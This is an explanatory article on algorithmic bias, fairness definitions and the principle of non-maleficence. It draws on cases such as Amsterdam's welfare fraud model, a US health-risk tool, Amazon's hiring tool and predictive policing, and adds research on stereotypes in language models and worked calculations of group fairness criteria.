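# Fairness and non-maleficence in AI design: harmful bias and the duty not to cause undue harm

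## Bias, fairness and the duty not to harm: the basic concepts

Organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or medical care, and whom to investigate for fraud. These systems learn patterns from records of past cases, and they make mistakes. Sometimes the mistakes fall more heavily on a protected group, meaning people who share a trait for which discrimination is restricted, such as race, sex, age or disability. Researchers mostly discuss this problem in terms of bias and fairness. Non-maleficence, a separate principle from medical ethics, is the duty not to cause undue harm. It is a philosophical concept, whereas the terms used to discuss bias are largely statistical.

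### A tool that flags people for a check

For several months of 2023, the city of Amsterdam tested a model called Slimme Check ("smart check") on applications for welfare benefits. Until then, staff had picked out the applications that looked mistaken and passed them to an investigator; now the model picked them out. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee then checked the result. A flag did not mean refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, according to Lighthouse Reports' analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Earlier reporting by the same investigative newsroom had shown that people can find such investigations traumatising.

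The model gave each application a predictive risk score, which is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a case is to have some outcome. If a tool gives a hundred people a score of 0.7 and seventy of them have the outcome, the score is accurate, even though thirty do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that one person whose outcome differs from the prediction does not show that the score was wrong.

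The tool raises a flag when a score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Amsterdam's was 0.56. The data do not determine this number. A lower threshold catches more of the faulty applications but also sends investigators to more people who have done nothing wrong.

Comparing the tool's flags with investigators' conclusions gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is a flagged application that warranted investigation, and a false positive is a flagged application that did not. A true negative is an unflagged application that did not warrant investigation, and a false negative is an unflagged application that did. "Positive" here means only that the tool raised a flag, which is bad for the applicant.

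The table shows the four outcomes for the first version of Amsterdam's model, per 1,000 applicants in each group. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published.

| Outcome | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives | 393 | 226 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, whether or not the model flagged them. Here it is 47% for Dutch applicants (209 plus 261, out of 1,000) and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flagged. It is 26% for Dutch applicants (137 of 530) and 44% for non-Dutch applicants (177 of 403). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed, which is 56% for Dutch applicants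 and 41% for non-Dutch applicants. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Among flagged applicants, 60% of the Dutch and 67% of the non-Dutch warranted investigation.

A non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistake was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who had made none, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Both statements are true of the same model because the first rate is a share of applicants who had made no mistake, while the second is a share of applicants who were flagged. The city chose a third measure, the wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group (13.7% of Dutch and 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly.

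Much of the confusion in this field comes from calculating rates with different denominators. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged. This differs from the usual definition and would reverse the comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

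Base rates can also be unreliable. In Amsterdam, "really has the outcome" meant that a city employee had judged the application worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that group's higher base rate would partly reflect that suspicion. A base rate also describes only the cases it was measured on. More than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this mismatch left the threshold too low for the live pilot, in which the model flagged too many people.

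The city gave up the project in November 2023. It reported on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that evaluators could not determine whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the detection of faulty applications hardly improved. Data protection law kept the individual records closed, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account of the model's performance is right.

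Unlike this scoring tool, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In post-training, they use examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant. There is usually no threshold, and often no single correct answer to compare the text with, so the output can't be sorted into the four outcomes. A request for a story about a nurse and a surgeon can still produce a stereotype, even though an auditor would find no lost job or loan to count.

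The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between tools that allocate benefits and burdens and tools that provide information, such as search engines and translation services. A language model can easily serve as both. When an employer asks one which of two hundred applicants to interview, its answer flags some of them, and an auditor can again count false positives and false negatives, as long as someone has established who was actually suitable.

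### Three meanings of "bias"

Someone who calls the Amsterdam model biased could mean at least three things: that it made systematic errors, that its results differed between groups, or that it discriminated wrongfully.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning error that tends to go in the same direction. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is biased in this sense, but not unjust. A model has the same sort of defect if it overestimates everybody's risk because its training data contained a much higher proportion of faulty applications than occurs in real life.

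"Bias" can also describe a difference between groups, such as false positive rates of 26% and 44%. Anyone with the four counts behind these rates can verify the difference, but it does not by itself imply that somebody did wrong or that the statistics contain an error. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) emphasises that an algorithm can reinforce an existing injustice by reproducing it accurately. For example, a lender's model may correctly predict that people from a poor district default more often, and still help to keep the district poor.

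A system wrongfully discriminates when it treats people worse because of a protected trait, or something closely tied to it, without adequate justification. The charge is moral and often also legal. Not every distinction between people is suspect in this way. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* explains that race and gender stand out because whole societies have been organised around them, which has limited people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. In March 2022, Amsterdam's participation council, a body of residents and interest-group representatives that advised the city on welfare, objected that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. That objection would apply even if the model had made exactly as many errors about the old as about the young. The developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory variables.

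A single definition can cover all of these uses. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, which may be statistical, social or moral. This definition is useful because it requires anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. It also explains why the source of the wrong may not be the code. They describe a university that predicts which students will succeed and measures success by first-year grades. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, a university that uses the predictions to award financial aid may disadvantage them, while one that uses the same code to direct extra support may favour them.

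Fazelpour and Danks point out that developers optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, and that choosing the measure is already a judgement about which kinds of performance matter. They are replying to the objection that an algorithm is only mathematics and can no more be biased than a hammer can. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that algorithms embody values, not whether those values are bad in a given case.

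Other writers define these terms differently. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for facts about a system and "fairness" for the moral assessment of them, and notes that designers sometimes introduce one bias on purpose to correct for another. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) says that machine learning researchers have "abused" the word "bias", and distinguishes discriminatory bias from erroneous bias and from a "productive" bias that every learning algorithm has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "algorithmic bias" more loosely, for outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". Conflating these meanings can lead to practical mistakes. A company may believe that it has answered a charge of discrimination by showing that its predictions are accurate, and a critic may take a gap between two groups as proof of discrimination.

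Fairness is most commonly understood as treating like cases alike, but people who accept this disagree about which similarities matter. Two applicants may be alike in having made no mistake or in having the same risk score, and the Amsterdam figures show how differently a model can perform on the two comparisons. Other complaints do not depend on comparing applicants. The participation council, for example, objected that processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. This objection would be just as strong if the city had treated every applicant identically. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such disproportion unfair, but the objection is close to the concern behind non-maleficence.

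### Non-maleficence, from medicine to AI

"First, do no harm" is an old maxim of medicine, but it became a separate principle of modern medical ethics fairly recently. In 1978 a US national commission issued the Belmont Report on research with human subjects. The commission was created largely because of public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers followed poor Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. The report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. White (2020) notes in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* that the report included "do no harm" as a rule under beneficence rather than listing non-maleficence as a separate principle. The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress separated the two in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which set out the four principles that medical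 ethicists still use: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

Non-maleficence and beneficence are easy to confuse because both concern harm. In its summary of the four principles, *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* defines non-maleficence as the principle that "one ought not to inflict evil or harm". Beneficence includes doing good, as well as preventing and removing harm from other sources. A city that sends an investigator to the home of a blameless applicant raises a question of non-maleficence. For the city to search its records for people who had never claimed benefits they were entitled to would be beneficence.

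The two duties also bind people differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules against harming are prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially, and they give moral reasons for legal bans. Rules of beneficence require positive action, allow some partiality, and rarely justify punishing people who don't follow them.

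Philosophers disagree about whether the duty not to harm is separate from the duty to help. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* cites William Frankena for the view that not harming is best understood as one part of beneficence. Bernard Gert, by contrast, held that ordinary morality obliges people only to refrain from causing harm, while helping is an ideal unless one's role requires it. The disagreement matters to system designers because a large benefit to many applicants can outweigh an injury to a few if the two duties are one, whereas the injury needs its own justification if they are separate. Even as a separate duty, the prohibition on harm is not absolute. Beauchamp and Childress expected their principles to conflict and, as *Gain-of-Function Research* notes, asked for a balance between them. The word "undue" in the principle also allows for justified harms, such as a surgeon's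 incision.

In *AI4People*, the report of a European committee of experts, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) took an important step in bringing the principle into AI ethics. They found 47 principles in six existing statements on AI ethics, including those of the 2017 Asilomar conference and the Partnership on AI. They argued that the four principles of medical ethics covered nearly all of these, and that a fifth, explicability, covered the rest. Explicability means that people must be able to understand how a system works and to hold somebody responsible for it. They treated non-maleficence as chiefly a matter of privacy, but also of security, misuse and caution about the future capabilities of AI, and they placed discrimination under justice.

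Floridi and colleagues also found it unclear in their six sources whether the duty to do no harm fell on the people developing AI or on the technology itself, "Frankenstein or his monster". They decided that the aim was to prevent harm from either. The original medical principle is clearer on this point, since the doctor both chooses the treatment and owes the duty.

The best-known count of how widely these principles had spread, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is now dated. It covered 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60 and beneficence in 41. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and the United Kingdom had produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Jobin and colleagues inferred that the AI community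 put preventing harm ahead of promoting good. That inference is shaky because they counted words such as "prevention" and "protection" as non-maleficence, and Beauchamp and Childress would assign much of that to beneficence.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* that hundreds of frameworks now exist, but little evidence shows that they have changed how developers build systems. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on the 11 principles from the 2019 review. Privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency mattered most overall. The largest cluster of participants, 47%, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

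The 2019 review also found that guideline writers understood harm primarily as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Discrimination therefore appears under non-maleficence in some documents and under justice in others, which makes the two principles look more alike than they are. Fairness is usually a comparison, whereas non-maleficence concerns what happens to each person. A city that needlessly investigated people from every group at the same high rate could satisfy fairness and still breach non-maleficence with every home visit.

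## How bias gets into an AI system

To build a prediction system, developers decide what it should predict, collect records of past cases, choose which features it may use and train a model on those records. When an organisation acts on the predictions, it creates new records, which developers may use to train the next version. Bias can enter at any of these stages, usually unintentionally, and careful work at one stage does not fix a fault at another.

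### Choosing what to predict

Databases rarely contain exactly what an organisation wants to know. Hospitals, for example, have no record of which patients will need extra help, so developers pick something in the data that seems close to it. Machine learning researchers call this stand-in the label. The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care.

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. Tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Outsiders seldom see how such products work, but the researchers had the tool's inputs,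 its scores and the patients' later health and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The tool calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims. The claims included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

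Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

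The gap came from the tool's label, which was each patient's cost. The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a company that checked its scores only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

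The researchers estimated the effect on selection in two ways. First, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Second, they trained new models that differed only in their label. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The retrained models give a more realistic idea of what a better label can achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be.

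Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. A health label is also imperfect, because a chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. The real gap in health may therefore have been larger than the measured one.

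### Gaps and old decisions in the records

A sensible label does not help much if the records cover some people poorly. Training usually minimises the average error over all records, so a large group counts for more than a small one. If one of two groups supplies 90% of the records, a change that lowers its error rate by one percentage point will reduce the average error even if it raises the other group's error rate by eight points. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) suggests that software which struggles to detect Black faces probably learned mostly from White ones. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 found that commercial face-analysis systems made most of their errors on darker-skinned women.

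Records can also preserve the judgement of the people who made them. In Amsterdam, as described above, an application counted as worth investigating because an employee had said so. Amazon had a related problem with an experimental hiring tool, which a team had been developing since 2014 to give job applicants between one and five stars (Dastin, *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, Reuters, 2018). The software looked for patterns in ten years of CVs, most of which came from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against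 Women*, American Civil Liberties Union).

Amazon abandoned the project. The tool had defects besides sexist data, which is often the only one people mention. According to the version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018), its results were almost random by the time the company shut it down. The account relies on five unnamed people, and no outside researcher has examined the model.

Some outcomes are never recorded. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If either was wrong about a group in the past, the data contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

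### Why deleting the protected trait fails

Withholding the protected trait from a model, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", fails to prevent bias. Other features act as proxies, meaning they carry information about the trait. The health-care tool was biased even though race was not among its inputs.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its loan officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of where the applicants lived. Ninety members of group A live in the north of the city and ten in the south, and the reverse is true of group B. The lender trains a model to imitate the officers, giving it each applicant's district but not their group. The officers approved 67 of the 100 applicants in the north (63 from group A and 4 from group B) and 43 of the 100 in the south. If the model approves anyone whose estimated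 chance of approval is above 50%, it will accept everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which means 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 80, even though the model never had access to applicants' group.

The lender could delete the district too, but other proxies would probably remain. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) observe that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that a person's vocabulary may reveal gender or upbringing. Even a criminal record can reflect how heavily police watched a group. Kusner and Loftus conclude that developers face a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

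Sometimes including a protected trait such as sex makes predictions fairer. The usual example is reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with the same risk score. Suppose 80 men and 20 women have identical criminal records, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women will reoffend. A model that ignores sex gives all of them the average, 56%. If a court treats anyone above 50% as high-risk, it will treat all 20 women that way, although 12 of them will not reoffend. A model that includes sex gives the men 60% and the women 40%, the correct rate for each group.

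This works only if the label is equally reliable for both groups. Adding race to the health-care tool would probably have changed little, because its scores already predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, and cost was the wrong thing to predict. An organisation can also use a protected trait to direct suspicion at people, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality in the childcare benefits scandal.

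### When decisions create the next data

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. PredPol, a well-known product, used mathematics from the study of earthquakes and assumed that each crime temporarily raises the expected number of crimes in the same area, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, the software did not use data on race, and the company said this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations associated with other systems. But PredPol learned from recorded incidents, which depend partly on where police go.

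Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the PredPol algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, and compared those estimates with the places the algorithm targeted. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though estimated drug use was similar across racial groups and slightly higher among White people, according to the American Mathematical Society's account of the study. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these crimes were added to the data, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

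People do not always use or buy drugs near home, which could make the estimates less accurate. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, for which home address is a reasonable guide. More importantly, the feedback effect does not depend on these estimates and would occur even if the initial records were perfectly representative.

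*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an imaginary urn to prove why these loops occur. Red balls stand for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The proportion of black balls reflects past recorded crime and also determines the chance that police will patrol district B the next day.

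Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of days in B (11 divided by 21). If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is indeed 52.4%. But once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, police also visit B more often, and the chance that the next new ball is black rises to 54.8%. In general, if the urn has *n*<sub>A</sub> red and *n*<sub>B</sub> black balls and the chances of finding a crime are *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the next new ball is black is

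*n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>).

Whenever B has the higher crime rate, this is greater than B's current share of the balls, so the share tends to keep growing and approaches 100% in the long run. A difference of one percentage point in crime is enough to eventually send practically every patrol to B. If the two districts have identical crime rates, the police may settle on almost any division of their time, depending on the initial records and luck, and they never discover that the districts are alike.

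Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to compare the district with the most recorded incidents to one chosen at random. The first had 609 incidents and the second had 7, although their estimated daily drug offences were 3.69 and 2.36. Patrols in proportion to these estimates would go to the first district 61% of the time, but in the simulation they ended up going there all the time. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

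One way to correct the data is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, in proportion to how often police visit each district. If police spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in the other, the method leaves out 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those in the second. Two districts with equal crime then contribute equally to the data (90% of visits times 10% of finds kept, and 10% of visits times 90% of finds kept). In simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. But the method assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate in both districts. If officers stop people on weaker grounds in one district, the correction would leave that bias in the records.

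All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police department considered PredPol but turned it down. The Markup notes that few independent researchers have studied such software with real data, because the companies have not published that data. The loop is a real property of the algorithm, but it is much less certain how strong the loop is in an actual city, where police also respond to emergency calls and ignore some predictions.

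### Language models: web text and post-training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from text that comes mostly from the web. The model learns to predict the text itself, so there is no separate label to choose badly. If writers usually refer to carpenters as "he", a model that predicts their writing well will do the same.

Web text can exaggerate imbalances that already exist in the world. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer in the text than in the American workforce. The model trained on this text under-represented women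 slightly more than the text did.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues investigated when such associations form. They tested more than 780 saved versions of models on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each model found more probable. In a small OLMo model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 6.8% of pre-training, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns grammar and facts.

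Removing the worst sources of training text can have mixed results. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from the forum Reddit. Leaving it out brought gender scores closer to neutral, but race scores improved on one test and worsened on the other. Chance can also affect bias. Ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

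The effect of post-training is less clear. Yahia and colleagues found that it only slightly changed the preference for stereotypes, but they tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, had reached a similar result for cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than social stereotypes. The models they trained on different sets of instructions mostly kept the biases of their pre-training.

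Studies of what models write have found larger changes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender. Compared with the version before post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewarded correct solutions to checkable tasks. By then, women made up a larger share of workers in the stories than in actual American employment for all but the most male-dominated jobs. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Thaler and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier OLMo model, with more women overall but little change in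 which jobs were most and least likely to be given to women.

Gadhia and colleagues could not find the cause in the example answers, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most gendered mentions of the 15 occupations were male. Part of the initial jump may come from the test, because a model without post-training can only continue a text and so needed a different prompt. The later versions all received the same prompt, but the estimates for them are too uncertain to show that each stage added to the effect.

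These results are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues, who measured the probabilities a model assigns to sentences rather than what it writes when asked for a story. Post-training may change how a model expresses an association without removing it. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that post-training barely changed which layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model contained the units linked to social bias.

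The effect of post-training on hiring decisions varies from one model to another. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. On average, callbacks shifted by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points towards Black and female applicants, but without two unusual models the shift for Black applicants was close to zero. The only change that was consistent across most of the models was a drop in callbacks for older applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) proposes that successive generations of post-training first moved models from favouring White applicants to favouring minority ones, and then towards neutrality, although only one model in its sample dates from 2023. Small shifts like these need to be compared with changes in how models react to irrelevant details, because *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which studied models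 as fact-checkers, found that their reactions to meaningless facts about a speaker also changed during training.

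## The main definitions of fairness and how each is computed

To check whether a system is biased against a group, researchers define fairness as a condition that the system either meets or fails. The simplest conditions, called group criteria, compare rates between groups. Others compare individuals, or compare how the system treats a person with how it would have treated them if they had belonged to a different group. In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a set of lecture notes from Harvard, de Raaij writes that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions in the past decade without agreeing on one.

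Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |

The tool meets some of the group criteria and fails others:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
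|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flag rate | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate and false positive rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% | No |
| Equal positive predictive value | Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% | Yes |

In the formulas below, *F* = 1 means the tool flags a person, *Y* = 1 means the person has the outcome, and *G* is the person's group. The expression P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) is the probability that the tool flags someone, given that they belong to group A.

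### Equal flag rates

Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(*F* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *G* = B).

This definition corresponds to the complaint that a system singles out one group, or passes it over when a flag brings something good, such as a job interview. The calculation does not use *Y*, which is an advantage when the records of who has the outcome are unreliable, as they may have been in Amsterdam.

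But a criterion that doesn't use *Y* doesn't measure whether the tool flags the right people. De Raaij imagines two groups of four applicants, with two qualified applicants in each. A classifier that accepts the two qualified applicants in one group and the two unqualified applicants in the other satisfies demographic parity, because it accepts half of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this can happen by accident when there is little data on one group. It can also result from carelessness or malice. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones.

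Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate tool whenever base rates differ, as Miconi observes in *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017). In the example, a perfect tool would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. A tool that had to flag 350 in each group would miss at least 150 people with the outcome in group A and wrongly flag at least 150 in group B. Whether that is worthwhile depends on why the base rates differ. The Stanford course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* treats this as a moral question about whether the difference reflects an injustice that the people making predictions are entitled to correct.

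### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It compares people in different groups who have the same true outcome:

P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The formula compares false positive rates when *y* = 0 and true positive rates (100% minus the false negative rates) when *y* = 1. A perfect tool always satisfies it. The tool in the example misses 20% of the people with the outcome in each group, but it wrongly flags 20% of those without the outcome in group A (100 of 500) and only 5% in group B (40 of 800). Miconi associates this criterion with the viewpoint of a defendant, who wants to know how likely the tool is to flag an innocent person.

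Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires equality only for *y* = 1. Hardt and colleagues had in mind outcomes such as repaying a loan, where the people with *Y* = 1 are those who deserve the good decision. If the example is about job interviews and *Y* = 1 means "suitable", equal opportunity seems a sensible protection, and the tool meets it by selecting 80% of the suitable people in each group. If the example is about fraud, the tool still satisfies the formula because it catches the same share of fraudsters in each group, but honest members of group A are four times as likely to be investigated as honest members of group B. For a tool whose flags harm people, the equivalent protection is an equal false positive rate.

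Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated its profit as a share of the maximum. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3%, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder to qualify than others. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict, although the scores predicted default better for White people. These figures do not estimate a real lender's losses, because the researchers counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. They chose this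 measure to make the differences between the criteria easier to see.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines similar conditions for tools that produce scores rather than flags. Balance for the positive class means that people with the outcome have the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome also have the same average score in each group.

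Unequal error rates do not always mean that a tool has treated a group badly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast, made a year ahead, for ten winter days in two cities. It gives each day an 80% chance of rain in the wet city and a 20% chance in the dry one. Rain then falls on eight days in the wet city and two in the dry one, as predicted. But the sunny days had a forecast of 80% in one city and 20% in the other, which violates balance, even though nobody could have identified those days in advance. The analogy is limited because recorded crime, unlike rain, depends on where people look for it.

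### Flags and scores that mean the same thing

Equal positive predictive value, also called predictive parity, requires a flag to be correct equally often in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = 1, *G* = B).

This criterion reflects the viewpoint of a judge or investigator, who sees the flag and wants to know how far to trust it. The corresponding complaint is that flags are wrong more often for one group than for another. The criterion does not account for people the tool doesn't flag. If the tool flagged only ten people in group B and was right about eight of them, its positive predictive value would still be 80%, but it would miss 192 of the 200 people with the outcome.

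Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of a score *S*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*.

Calibration addresses the complaint that a tool exaggerates one group's risk. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without it, users of the scores have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The table above contains only flags, but "flagged" and "not flagged" can serve as a crude two-value score. This score is not calibrated. Although 80% of flags are correct in both groups, 20% of unflagged people in group A have the outcome (100 of 500), compared with only 5% in group B (40 of 800).

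Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal positive predictive values at a given threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. In group A, half of the people above it score 0.9 and half score 0.7, while in group B everyone above it scores 0.6. Positive predictions will then be correct 80% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. Hardt and colleagues correctly explain that positive predictive values also depend on how the scores are distributed above the threshold, contrary to the Stanford chapter's claim that calibration ensures equality at every threshold.

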